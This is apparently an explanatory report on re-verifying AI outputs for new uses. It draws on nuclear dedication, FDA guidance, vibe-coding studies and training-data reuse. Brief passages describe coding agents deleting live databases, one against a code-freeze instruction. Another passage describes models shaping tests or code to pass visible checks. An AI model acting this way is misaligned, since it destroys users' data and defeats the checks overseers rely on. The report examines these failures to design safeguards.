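The nearest equivalent for single outputs is the Article 50(4) duty to label certain published text. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This duty would not apply to the purchasing department if it relied on the supplier briefing only internally, however large the contract.

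## Checking an output again for its new use

Once someone notices that an output's use has changed, they have to work out what to check. Nuclear power plants have had a procedure for a similar problem since the late 1970s. American plants used to buy safety equipment from suppliers whose quality programmes met federal nuclear rules. As fewer new plants were built, many suppliers dropped those programmes, and plants could buy some spare parts only as ordinary commercial goods. The plants needed a way to decide whether a commercial valve or relay was good enough for a safety system.

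Engineers call the procedure *commercial-grade dedication*. The buyer works out which characteristics of an ordinary item matter for a particular safety use, then verifies each one. The main guideline is *Plant Engineering* (2014), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the American electricity industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts it with a few exceptions, listed in the NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017). EPRI wrote the guideline for nuclear plants, but most of its steps also suit AI outputs.

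### A dose routine moves to a clinic

Suppose a pharmacology lecturer asks a language model for a short routine that works out how much liquid medicine to give a patient. The dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and each millilitre of the liquid contains 25 mg, so

volume in mL = 5 × weight in kg / 25

A patient weighing 70 kg needs 350 mg, or 14 mL. The lecturer tests the routine on ten textbook cases, with patients between 50 and 80 kg, and every answer matches the book to the nearest millilitre. A year later, a children's clinic wants its nurses to use the routine to decide how much to draw into a syringe. A real clinic would also have to follow the rules on medical software, which this example leaves out.

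Hanford Vit Plant's *Commercial Grade Dedication*, training slides from a Washington State plant designed to turn radioactive waste into glass, lists the steps in order. The buyer starts by identifying the item, which for the clinic means recording the file's hash, the model's version and the prompt. EPRI separates such identifying details from the characteristics that make an item safe. A buyer should always confirm the part number, but a valve with the right number can still leak. Similarly, a matching hash shows only that the clinic is testing the file it will run.

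The next step is to *bound the application*, or state exactly where the item will be used. The clinic limits the routine to this one medicine at this one strength, for patients from 2 to 100 kg, with a nurse measuring the dose by syringe. These bounds exclude doses given by infusion pump or by parents at home.

Dedication can't begin until someone has completed and accepted a design, because EPRI doesn't intend dedication for judging whether a design is good. The lecturer's routine has no design apart from its code, so the clinic's pharmacist has to write one. It gives the formula, sets a maximum dose of 400 mg, and specifies rounding volumes to 0.01 mL below 1 mL and to 0.1 mL above. Testing the code can't show whether 5 mg per kilogram is the right dose for a newborn, because that is a medical question.

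The clinic then defines the routine's *safety function*, which is to give a volume within 5% of the correct one or else give no answer. It lists the ways the routine could fail to do this, and uses them to choose the *critical characteristics*, the ones that give reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function once someone has verified them. Not every requirement is critical. The clinic might want the routine to show its working, but a missing explanation wouldn't change the dose. For each critical characteristic, the clinic chooses a test and an acceptance value before running anything:

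| Possible failure | Critical characteristic | Test | Acceptance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding distorts a small dose | Correct volume at every weight | Compare with the pharmacist's own figures at every 0.1 kg from 2 to 100 kg | Within 5% at all 981 weights |
| A heavy patient gets too much | Dose never exceeds 400 mg | Run every weight above 80 kg | 16 mL each time |
| The scale sends pounds | Weight arrives in kilograms | Put a 10 kg test weight on the installed scale | 2 mL |
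| Someone enters an impossible weight | Routine refuses to answer | Enter a blank, zero, a negative number and 1,000 | Error message and no volume |

The routine fails the first test. It rounds to whole millilitres, as the textbook does. For a 3 kg baby who needs 0.6 mL, it returns 1 mL, which is 67% too much, and for a 2 kg baby it returns zero. It also has no maximum dose, so a 100 kg patient would get 20 mL instead of 16 mL. Its dose is off by more than 5% at over 400 of the 981 weights, but at none between 50 and 80 kg.

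Testing ten weights picked at random from the clinic's range would have had about a 99.5% chance of exposing a fault, while testing a thousand from the lecturer's range would have exposed none. Working out how many cases to check is therefore of little use until someone has defined the range of inputs the new use will involve.

The scale test has to wait until the clinic has installed the routine, because the fault could be in the connection to the scale. The Hanford slides likewise allow buyers to verify some characteristics during manufacture, some on delivery and some after installation.

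The last step is to record the reason for each choice. The NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*, the instructions its inspectors follow, allows engineers to use judgement to choose critical characteristics if they record enough for another qualified person to verify the reasoning. When a dedicated item fails, inspectors ask whether the list left out a characteristic that mattered. They then examine other items the same organisation accepted for similar uses. If the clinic finds a failure missing from its table, it should likewise recheck any other routines it accepted with the same list.

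### Which acceptance methods carry over

Nuclear buyers have four methods for verifying a critical characteristic, and can combine them. One of them, *special tests and inspections*, takes place after the item arrives. This method carries over best to AI outputs, because the clinic can run the routine as often as it likes without wearing it out.

Sampling works differently for AI outputs, though. A plant can test one piece of metal and accept the rest of the batch if records show that every piece came from the same melt. Without that kind of control, the NRC says the buyer may have to test each item. Two routines generated from the same prompt can't be treated as a batch, because one may round correctly while the other doesn't. But copies of a file with the same hash are identical, so one set of tests covers them all if they run in the same environment.

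The second method is a *commercial-grade survey*, in which the buyer examines the supplier's controls on a particular characteristic and watches the supplier's staff apply them. NRC guidance says not to rely on a survey alone if the supplier's controls are undocumented or ineffective. If the buyer uses someone else's survey, it must confirm that the survey covered the characteristics its own application needs.

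A model developer's published test results are a little like a survey done by somebody else. They may show that the model usually writes working code, but the developer had no procedure controlling how this routine would round 0.6 mL. A survey would be more useful if an organisation generated all its code in a fixed way, with a dated model version and compulsory tests, because an inspector could examine those controls and watch whether staff followed them.

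In *source verification*, the buyer's inspector watches the work at the supplier's premises. The plan can include *hold points*, where work stops until the inspector approves it. This is useful when nobody can check a characteristic once the item is finished. It is too late to do this for the lecturer's routine, which the model wrote with nobody watching. If the clinic asks for a new routine, it can create a hold point by having the pharmacist approve the design and tests before the model writes any code.

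The fourth method is a *performance record*. The NRC accepts industry-wide data alone only if the data apply directly to the item's critical characteristics and intended use, and it wants buyers to combine performance records with at least one other method. A model's average record is much less specific than the data the NRC would accept alone. Suppose 95% of the dose routines a model writes are sound. If a faulty routine would do the clinic 1,000 times as much harm as a sound one would do it good, the clinic needs a probability of at least 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, that a routine is sound before accepting it. The 95% average is a reasonable starting point for the prior, but it is far below that threshold.

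The routine's record may not help much either. Students might have used it 2,000 times without finding a mistake, but if all their imaginary patients were adults, that doesn't show whether it works for babies. Even 300 correct answers for patients like the clinic's would only rule out error rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a clinic giving 40 doses a day, a 1% error rate could mean a wrong dose every two or three days.

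### How the FDA matches evidence to use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a more flexible way to decide how much evidence to ask for. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information for decisions about whether drugs are safe, effective and well made. A company would define the question it wants to answer, describe the model's *context of use*, and assess the risk. It would then plan how to show the model's output is credible, carry out the plan, document the results and any deviations, and decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

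The context of use is the model's specific role and scope, including whether other evidence will help answer the question. Risk depends on *model influence*, which is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be.

In one of the FDA's two invented examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The company wants an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because it alone would decide, and the consequence of a mistake is high because it could leave someone far from treatment. Together, these make the risk high.

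In the other example, an AI system examines images of vials to see whether each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. The consequence is again high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

This framework wouldn't apply to the clinic, which isn't seeking approval for a drug, but the same reasoning is useful. A wrong answer in class might lose a student a mark, but in the clinic it could harm a baby. If the routine alone sets the volume, influence and consequence are both high. If a nurse also works out each dose by hand and compares the two answers, the influence falls and the risk drops to medium. The consequence stays high because the FDA judges it from the decision, regardless of how anyone uses the model.

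Adding a nurse also changes what the clinic should test. When people work with a model, the FDA wants companies to evaluate how well the people and the model perform together, rather than testing the model alone. The clinic could include some wrong volumes in a training session and count how many the nurses notice.

The FDA takes a similar view of methods that replace animal testing. It keeps a database of their past uses but warns that using a method in one review doesn't make it generally approved, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). That review's conclusions may depend on the product, the data and the particular application.

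The AI framework was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* web page and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. The commissioner, Marty Makary, and the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had left by then. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the turnover made it uncertain how quickly the agency's AI plans would move forward. Even the final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules.

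### Choices at the gate

When the existing evidence isn't enough for the new use, the clinic could extend the old check, do a new one, regenerate or rewrite the routine, restrict its use, or have a named person accept the risk.

**Extending the old check** makes sense if the output hasn't changed and the new use needs more of the same evidence. The purchasing department did this when it had someone check 22 more claims in the supplier briefing. For the dose routine, it would mean adding cases with the children's weights to the lecturer's ten. She listed her cases, so the clinic knows which part of the range they cover.

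Checking from scratch is better if the record of the earlier check is missing, if the output has changed since then, or if the new use depends on a different property. The lecturer never tested what happens when someone leaves a weight blank, so her earlier work can't save any effort on that test.

**Regenerating or rewriting** code that nobody understands is often cheaper than repairing it. Suppose the clinic pays £500 for the pharmacist's design and tests, whichever routine it uses. A programmer would charge £300 to understand and repair the lecturer's version. Generating a new one from the design would cost £20 and having the programmer read it would cost £150, so starting again would save £130. For a formula this short, the programmer could also write the routine by hand.

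The drawback of generating a new routine is that all the earlier evidence concerned a different program. The NRC treats a replacement part as identical only if it meets strict conditions, such as having the same supplier, design, materials and manufacturing process. Meeting the same industry standard isn't enough. By that test, a new routine from the same prompt wouldn't count as identical, since the model could produce different code the second time.

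Losing the ten textbook cases hardly matters, because the pharmacist's tests cover them. But suppose nurses had spent a year comparing the old routine with their own calculations, and repeating this would cost £2,000. Repairing one line might leave most of that evidence usable, but a new routine would need all of it again. Regenerating is cheaper only if producing and checking the new code costs less than making the repair and replacing the evidence it invalidates. Software can rerun saved tests on the new version at almost no cost, so the main loss is the evidence that came from people reading and using the old one.

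**Restricting the use** lets the clinic keep an output that passed only part of the check. The lecturer's routine works for patients between 50 and 80 kg, and the clinic could make it reject any other weight, though this would exclude most patients at a children's clinic. The people who use the output also have to know about the restrictions. When another company has dedicated a part, NRC inspectors check that the buyer receives any restrictions in writing.

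**Accepting the risk by name** has no equivalent in dedication. If a buyer can't verify a critical characteristic, EPRI says the buyer can't dedicate the item. The clinic might accept a risk this way if the gap is small and temporary. Suppose a repaired routine passes every test except the scale test, which can't be run until Monday. The clinic's director could sign to accept the risk for the weekend, on condition that nurses enter weights themselves and calculate every dose by hand. Nobody should sign for the original routine, because the clinic already knows it would give some babies an overdose.

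### Keeping the second check independent

A second check adds little if it repeats the mistakes of the first. People who know that an output has already passed may not look as hard, so the pharmacist should work out the 981 volumes before seeing any of the routine's answers. Someone still has to read the old record to decide what the new check should cover, but a colleague can do that. The nurses should also calculate each dose before looking at the screen. Otherwise someone who sees "1 mL" may look for a way to agree with it, and the routine would have more influence than the clinic assumed.

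#### Checking with another model

AI reviewers often share mistakes, as the models in the *SynthAVE* study of product labels did.

To see what such correlations could do to a second check, suppose an AI reviewer misses a share m of faulty routines, and a second reviewer is equally good overall. If their misses have correlation ρ, the second reviewer will overlook a share m + ρ × (1 − m) of the faults that the first one missed. With m at 20% and the correlations from that study, the results for 1,000 faulty routines are:

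| Second reviewer | Correlation | Share of the first reviewer's misses it also misses | Faulty routines that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 20% | 40 |
| Model from another family | 0.34 | 47% | 94 |
| Model from the same family | 0.53 | 62% | 125 |

The first reviewer alone would let 200 faulty routines through, so adding even a related model helps. But the number that pass both reviews could be two or three times the 40 expected if the reviewers' errors were independent. If the same model reviews the code twice, the correlation is probably higher still, and at 0.8, 168 faulty routines would get through. The correlations come from labelling products and could be quite different for reviewing code.

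A plain program that recalculates every volume from the pharmacist's formula would catch the rounding fault, however many AI reviewers had missed it.

#### Tests that fit the output

Suppose someone shows the lecturer's routine to a model and asks for tests. The model may run the code, which gives a 3 kg baby 1 mL, and record that wrong dose as the expected answer. The routine then passes, as will any later version with the same fault. The NRC describes similar trouble with reverse engineering, when engineers try to work out a replacement part's important characteristics from an existing part. The expected answers should therefore come from the pharmacist's design.

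Tests can also lose their value if the model sees them while writing the code. The FDA says test data should be independent of the data used to develop a model, for example by coming from a different clinical trial or health system. It asks companies to justify any overlap. The clinic can likewise keep some of its tests hidden from the model.

Suppose 30% of the routines a model generates are sound, and that all of the sound ones and 5% of the bad ones pass a set of hidden tests. A routine that passes then has about a 90% chance of being sound. If the model could see the tests and adjusted its code to pass them, 40% of the bad routines might pass, and that chance would drop to about 52%. This ignores any faults the model actually fixes in the process. Generating ten routines and keeping the first that passes doesn't in itself weaken the result, provided the model never learns which tests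 the earlier ones failed.

The pharmacist's design also needs to be independent. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write its product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), investigators found gaps in how the company had validated its manufacturing process, and its representatives allegedly said they hadn't known about the requirements because the AI hadn't flagged them. Comparing the procedures with the specifications would not reveal a requirement missing from both.

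The clinic can estimate how good its second check is by planting faults in copies of the routine and counting how many the reviewer finds. Ten planted faults can reveal a very poor reviewer but give only a rough estimate. If the reviewer finds eight, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The planted faults should resemble the ones the clinic worries about, since a reviewer who spots every missing bracket may still overlook a dose in the wrong units.

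## Moving prototype code into production

The clinic's dose routine took one number and returned another, so the pharmacist could test every weight in its range. But a generated prototype is often a whole application, with screens, a database and connections to outside services, so nobody can list everything people might do with it. Prototypes often reach *production*, the live environment where software serves its real users, without anyone deciding that they should.

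Suppose the manager of a community music centre, who doesn't program, asks an AI app builder for a tool to book rehearsal rooms. By the end of the afternoon she has one that shows a calendar, stores names and phone numbers, and sends confirmation emails. Five staff use it for two months to enter bookings that members make by phone. The centre then decides to let its 2,000 members book and pay online.

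### How a prototype goes live

Cito and Bork point out that a generated prototype may already connect to payment providers and serve real users. The manager's tool emails real members, and nothing on its screens shows which parts are missing.

The prototype may also be on the internet already. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes browser-based builders such as Lovable and Replit, which let people with no programming experience describe an application and then run it at a web address. The manager could open the tool to members by sending them the link. Installing software on a server used to take time, during which an engineer might have asked whether it was ready. Cito and Bork argue that this delay has largely disappeared.

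Like the retailer's analyst, the manager can't warn anyone about shortcuts she never knew about. The tool doesn't stop members from seeing each other's bookings, because the question didn't come up when only five trusted staff used it. Their two months of use without trouble showed that the calendar works but didn't test what a stranger could do with it.

### What the reviews found

*Vibe coding*, a term Andrej Karpathy introduced in 2025, means describing software in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little or no reading. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources published between January 2022 and 9 September 2026 on vibe coding and related practices. Seventy-six were peer-reviewed, and the other 190 were *grey literature*, such as blogs, company reports and videos.

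None of the 266 sources in the review evaluates the move from prototype to production, a rule for deciding when to make it, or a scheme that sets stricter requirements for riskier software. Advice on these matters is common, and 20 of the sources say when to avoid vibe coding altogether, but none measures whether following such advice prevents harm. This lack of evidence doesn't mean that rules for moving prototypes into production fail.

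The review includes 38 evaluations of individual safeguards from 32 sources, mostly of automated testing and human review. Some found benefits, while others found mixed or limited results. Several of the good results came from tools in which the safeguard was only one part, so its own contribution is unclear. No source evaluated provenance tracking.

Sources that report use in production mention checks about as often as other sources do. Testing pipelines or human review appear in 35 of the 41 sources that report production use (85%), and in 55 of the other 63 sources on where people use vibe coding (87%). Siddeeq and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because most sources mention these checks whatever their subject. A source can also recommend a check that nobody carried out.

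*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) draws on 518 short accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, articles and other grey literature. Of these accounts, 132 concerned quality checks. People skipped testing and review in 36% of the 132, trusted the code without checking it in 18%, and asked the AI to check its own work in 10%. They tested or edited the code manually in 29%.

These percentages can't show how common skipped checks are. They are shares of coded passages rather than people, and one article could supply several passages. Some passages are only a reporter's general comment, such as that businesses often trust AI-generated code uncritically. The selection rules also excluded accounts of experienced developers who supervised the code closely and didn't skip checks, so careful work was bound to be underrepresented. The review does establish that some people release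 code they haven't checked, and that many know the code's limits. Of 114 passages on quality, 68% described the code as quick to produce but flawed.

### What happens to AI-written code after release

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined code from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They searched for *commits* (saved changes) whose records named an AI assistant. They found about 302,600 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, across 6,299 projects.

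They checked the code before and after each commit with *static analysis* tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program. They counted an issue as introduced by the commit only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed. Then they looked for the same issue in the project's latest version.

The AI-assisted commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were *code smells*, patterns that make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily break it. Another 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

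Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue, and those that did introduced 17.5 on average. Someone with little time can therefore use free tools of this kind to pick out a small share of the changes to read first.

Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The rate was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If maintainers kept finding and fixing issues steadily, far fewer of the old ones should remain. Issues that survive the first few weeks may therefore tend to stay, but the comparison is only suggestive because the age groups come from different periods and different mixes of projects.

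Some of the faults would be easy to miss in a demonstration. In Firecrawl, a popular tool, an assistant added a reference to a variable that didn't exist. The program crashed only when someone used the function containing that reference, and the maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In a Microsoft project, an assistant built a database query directly from text that a user could supply, which might have let an attacker run their own commands. That code stayed in place for several weeks.

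The study is of limited use to anyone deciding whether to release a prototype. It included only projects with at least 100 stars, which are public bookmarks from other users. This rule alone removed about 98% of the candidates, probably including personal prototypes. The remaining projects were established and had accepted AI-assisted changes, but most had probably never been AI-generated prototypes.

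A surviving issue may also be harmless, such as an unused variable that never affects anyone. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 14% were not real, and that the automatic tracking had wrongly labelled about 15% as surviving or gone. An issue can disappear when someone deletes the whole file, even if nobody noticed the fault.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-assisted commits with human ones, because people often use AI without leaving any trace. Two companies have published comparisons, but both sell products that address the problem. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the code-review company CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code across 470 proposed changes. The security firm Apiiro found that developers who used AI introduced roughly ten times as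 many security issues as those who didn't. The gap suggests that the results depend heavily on what each company counts. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* reports that Veracode, which sells security testing, puts the share of AI-generated code with vulnerabilities at 45%.

In a July 2025 survey by Fastly, which sells website delivery and security services, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI-written code used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. Nolan suggests that juniors may not yet see the faults they are adding.

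### Missing access rules in Lovable applications

CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concerns websites that people generated with Lovable. In many such applications, the visitor's browser sends requests straight to a hosted database, which then needs rules for who may read or change each row. According to the entry, these rules were insufficient on generated sites, so people who had not logged in could read or alter the data.

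A demonstration would not have revealed this, because when an honest user opens such a site, the page requests only that user's records and everything looks private. An attacker can bypass the page and query the database for every row.

Lovable disputed the entry, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own application. Even if that is right, the job then falls to someone like the music centre's manager, who may not know that access rules exist.

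### Amazon's outages in 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents within a week in early March 2026. The longest left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises reports by the *Financial Times* and CNBC based on internal documents. An early version of a document for that week's operations meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

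According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the *Financial Times* also reported a new rule that would require a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. In its public statement of 11 March, the company said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the scale of the damage on its own systems, which let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

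The two accounts are partly compatible. Amazon's statement covers outages from a single week, while the internal document reportedly described a trend over several months. Controlled friction could also apply to every change in a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The sign-off rule remains disputed, so it would be wrong to cite it as a policy Amazon adopted.

Even on Amazon's account, an engineer acted in a live system on AI advice that no one had checked for stakes that high. A gate that applied only to AI-written code would have let this change through. A limit on how much of the store one change can affect would have helped wherever the mistake came from.

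Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a separate incident in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region but blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", according to The Stack, which notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer. Amazon has confirmed this review requirement, unlike the sign-off rule. The requirement depends on access to live systems, so nobody has to work out which code an AI wrote.

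### Promoting the booking tool

The music centre hires a programmer to prepare the booking tool for its members. No study has tested her procedure as a whole, and the evidence for its steps varies:

| Step | What it produces | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of code, services, keys and accounts | Advice only |
| Data and permissions | Less stored data and narrower access | Individual incidents |
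| Threat model | A list of who might misuse the tool, and how | An untested scenario from Cito and Bork |
| Access rules | Scripted requests with expected answers | Benchmarks in which working code failed security tests |
| Failure and load tests | Results for outages and busy periods | Evaluations of software testing in general, with varied results |
| Named owner | A person with authority to switch the tool off | Advice only |
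| Rewrite or keep | A decision for each part of the code | Reasoning only |

For the inventory, she lists every component of the tool and every service it contacts. She finds that the tool sends confirmation emails through the manager's personal account, which has a limit of 100 a day. The account's key, which works like a password, is in the code that the tool sends to every visitor's browser. Commit trailers would add little here because AI wrote all the code.

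She then looks at the data and finds that the model included a date-of-birth field that nobody needs, and that staff have recorded a few members' health conditions in a notes box. The centre deletes both so that the data can't leak. The tool's database account can delete whole tables, which the tool never needs to do, so she removes that permission.

AI coding agents need limits too. Nolan describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, let Claude Code update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small set-up mistake, the agent treated the live system as safe to delete and erased a database holding years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. Cito and Bork mention an agent on Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all code changes. Denying an agent access to the live system is therefore safer than telling it not to touch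 that system. The programmer makes a separate copy of the tool for development, gives the agent access only to that copy, and practises restoring the live database from a backup. These incidents show that agents can delete live data, but they don't show how much such precautions reduce the risk.

A *threat model* is a list of who might misuse a system, what they could gain and how they might do it. The list was short while only staff used the tool. Now a member could look up when someone else will be alone in a rehearsal room, mark an unpaid booking as paid, or reserve every Friday evening and sell the slots. A former employee might still have a working login.

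To find weaknesses in the code, the programmer can use a method that Cito and Bork suggest. She traces each step from a member's click to a confirmed booking and links it to the code behind it. In their example, such a trace might show that an application calls a paid service before checking whether the user has subscribed, or checks only in the browser, where an attacker can bypass the check.

The trace shows what the tool does, which may not be what the centre wants. If any user can cancel any booking, that could be a fault or a convenience for the staff. Only the manager can say which, so the programmer writes each proposed rule in plain words for her to confirm.

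She then turns the confirmed rules into tests. The tool has four kinds of user (strangers, members, staff and the manager) and five tables of data, and a user might try to read, add, change or delete records. That makes 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations. She has to test each member combination twice, once on the member's own records and once on somebody else's, which adds 20 more. She writes a script that sends all 100 requests directly to the database, bypassing the screens, and compares the results with the manager's rules.

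A demonstration by one honest member might cover six of the 100 requests, all of which the tool should allow. If one rule is wrong, testing ten requests at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding it, while the script always finds it, provided the manager's rules are right. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* showed that code can pass functional tests and still be open to attack, which is fairly good evidence for testing security separately, but it didn't measure how many faults a script like this would catch.

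Failure tests show what the tool does when something it relies on stops working. Liu and colleagues found 41,374 cases of broad exception handling, more than any other single issue. Code with this problem catches every kind of error and may carry on. In the booking tool, a member could receive a confirmation even though the payment service refused their card. The programmer blocks the connection to the payment service and checks that the booking stays unconfirmed and that somebody gets an alert. She also simulates a payment that succeeds just before the connection drops, since the member might try again and pay twice.

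Load tests check for faults that appear only when many people use the tool at once. The prototype checks whether a slot is free and then saves the booking. If these two steps take 0.2 seconds together and a second request for the same slot arrives during that time, both members get the room. Five staff taking phone calls would rarely enter two requests for the same slot that close together.

But suppose that when bookings open for a new term, 600 members try for 60 slots in the first minute, with ten members after each slot. If their requests arrive at random moments, the chance that a given slot is double-booked is

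1 − (1 − 0.2/60)^10

or about 3.3%. Across 60 slots, the centre can expect about two double bookings, and there is an 87% chance of at least one. Opening the tool to a small group first probably wouldn't reveal the fault. If 50 members chose among the same 60 slots at random, the chance of a double booking would be only about 9%.

The remedy is a database rule that prevents a second booking for the same room and time. The programmer tests it by sending 50 simultaneous requests for one slot and checking that exactly one succeeds.

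The music centre also needs a named owner for the tool, who receives its alerts, approves changes and can switch it off without asking anyone. In IT Brew, John Callery-Coyne of the software company ReflexAI recommends human ownership of AI-generated code, automated tests, and monitoring that lets a team undo a bad change quickly. Fawzy and colleagues advise recording why someone accepted an AI-generated change, which checks it passed and which risks remain. The tool's owner could keep this record, along with the limits of the use it is now cleared for, such as 2,000 members and three rooms.

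At a gate, a programmer can choose separately for each part of an application whether to rewrite the code or keep it. Suppose the tool has 6,000 lines, of which 900 handle logins, bookings and payments. If she can carefully read 150 lines an hour, reading everything would take 40 hours. Rewriting the 900 lines from the manager's rules might take 24 hours, and she would then understand the code that could do the most harm. She could keep the generated screens, because the database would enforce the access rules whatever the screens did.

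Screens can still cause harm, though. If a screen displays a member's text without first making it safe, that text could contain code that runs with the permissions of any staff member who opens the page. She should therefore scan the remaining 5,100 lines for this kind of fault, even if she doesn't read them all.

The manager built the prototype in an afternoon, but that is a poor guide to how long this work will take. Michels and colleagues contrast field experiments in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week with independent trials in which AI made developers 19% slower. They conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code and that the gain shrinks or reverses on mature code, though no study in their review was designed to test this. If the work on payments takes longer than expected, the centre could open the calendar to members first and keep taking money at the desk.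 The access rules would still need to be in place before any member logged in.

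## Admitting model-generated text as training data

A retailer's help desk uses a language model to draft replies to customers' emails, and a member of staff reads each draft before sending it. After a year the company has 10,000 of these replies and wants to use them to train a smaller, cheaper model that will answer customers without staff involved.

Each reply has passed a check, but only for one customer. Suppose a woman who had bought a lamp a week earlier asked how long she had to return it, and the drafted answer was "about a month". The limit is 28 days, but she had plenty of time left, so sending the reply was reasonable. If the same reply is used as a training example, the new model could learn that the limit is about a month and might repeat this to someone on day 29.

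A training set also has properties that no single item shows, such as which topics are missing. Staff always wrote the replies about product recalls themselves, so the archive of model-written replies contains none on that topic. Even if all 10,000 replies were perfect, the new model would have no example of how to answer someone whose heater has caught fire.

Individual training examples don't always need to meet a higher standard. One engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that when a model labels training data, most of the labels only need to be good enough. Another participant described using different acceptance thresholds for training data and for the validation data that developers use to judge a model. This makes sense because scattered mistakes among thousands of training examples may largely cancel out, while a wrong answer in the validation data penalises every model that gets the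 question right. But mistakes don't cancel out if many examples contain the same one, as they would if the help desk's model always wrote "about a month".

### How generated data passes for observed data

A team might find another team's two-year-old archive of model-generated text in a folder called "customer replies" and assume that staff wrote it. Arthur and Schwartz (2026), in *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data*, call this *ground truth drift*. Ground truth is the data that engineers treat as correct, and it drifts when generated material enters it without anyone noticing or deciding that it should. A single reuse is enough to cause this, even if the data doesn't change. Over time, people and models can come to rely on a growing body of material that nobody vouched for.

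Their example is a 2021 dataset of artificial chest X-rays, many of which are labelled "no finding". In the US National Institutes of Health's labelling scheme, this means that none of 14 specific conditions is present. It doesn't mean that the patient is healthy, or even that the image is good enough for a diagnosis. One image labelled "no finding" has branching threads where the lungs should be. A researcher who took the label to mean "healthy" would train a model on a claim that nobody had made. The example doesn't show how often this mistake happens.

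Statistical checks alone may not reveal such problems. Arthur and Schwartz also generated artificial census records, which scored in the mid-80s on a standard measure of statistical similarity to the real data. But even in the best version, about 12% of the records contained logical errors, such as negative capital gains.

Developers often train on other models' outputs deliberately. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 families of AI models by reading technical reports and recording every dataset, benchmark, website and model that had contributed. It found 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. The map for OLMo 3, an openly documented model family from the research institute Ai2, has 681 items. It shows that OLMo 3's developers pre-trained the model partly on text generated by its predecessor, OLMo 2.

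According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 explains that an early version repeated false statements Claude 3 had made up, because the developers had unintentionally included Claude 3's outputs in the text they collected from the web.

A developer can also miss a dependency several steps back. OLMo 3's developers avoided direct use of Meta's Llama models because of the licence. But they used questions from a dataset, and some of those questions came from an earlier dataset whose creators had rewritten them with Llama 3.1. In 14 of the 15 maps, some dependencies came from a source that the documents didn't name. The true number of dependencies is probably higher, because the researchers read only one document for each item and stopped tracing whenever they reached a website or another major model.

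### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered outputs got worse and lost variety. Rare cases tend to disappear first. Researchers call this decline *model collapse*, although they don't agree on a formal definition.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 emails, two of which are about recalls. Each model learns the mix in its training data exactly and generates 1,000 new emails, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of the first model's emails is about a recall is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. If this happens, no later model can learn about recalls, because each is trained only on its predecessor's outputs. The chance that recalls have disappeared rises to about 54% by the fifth round and about 71% by the tenth.

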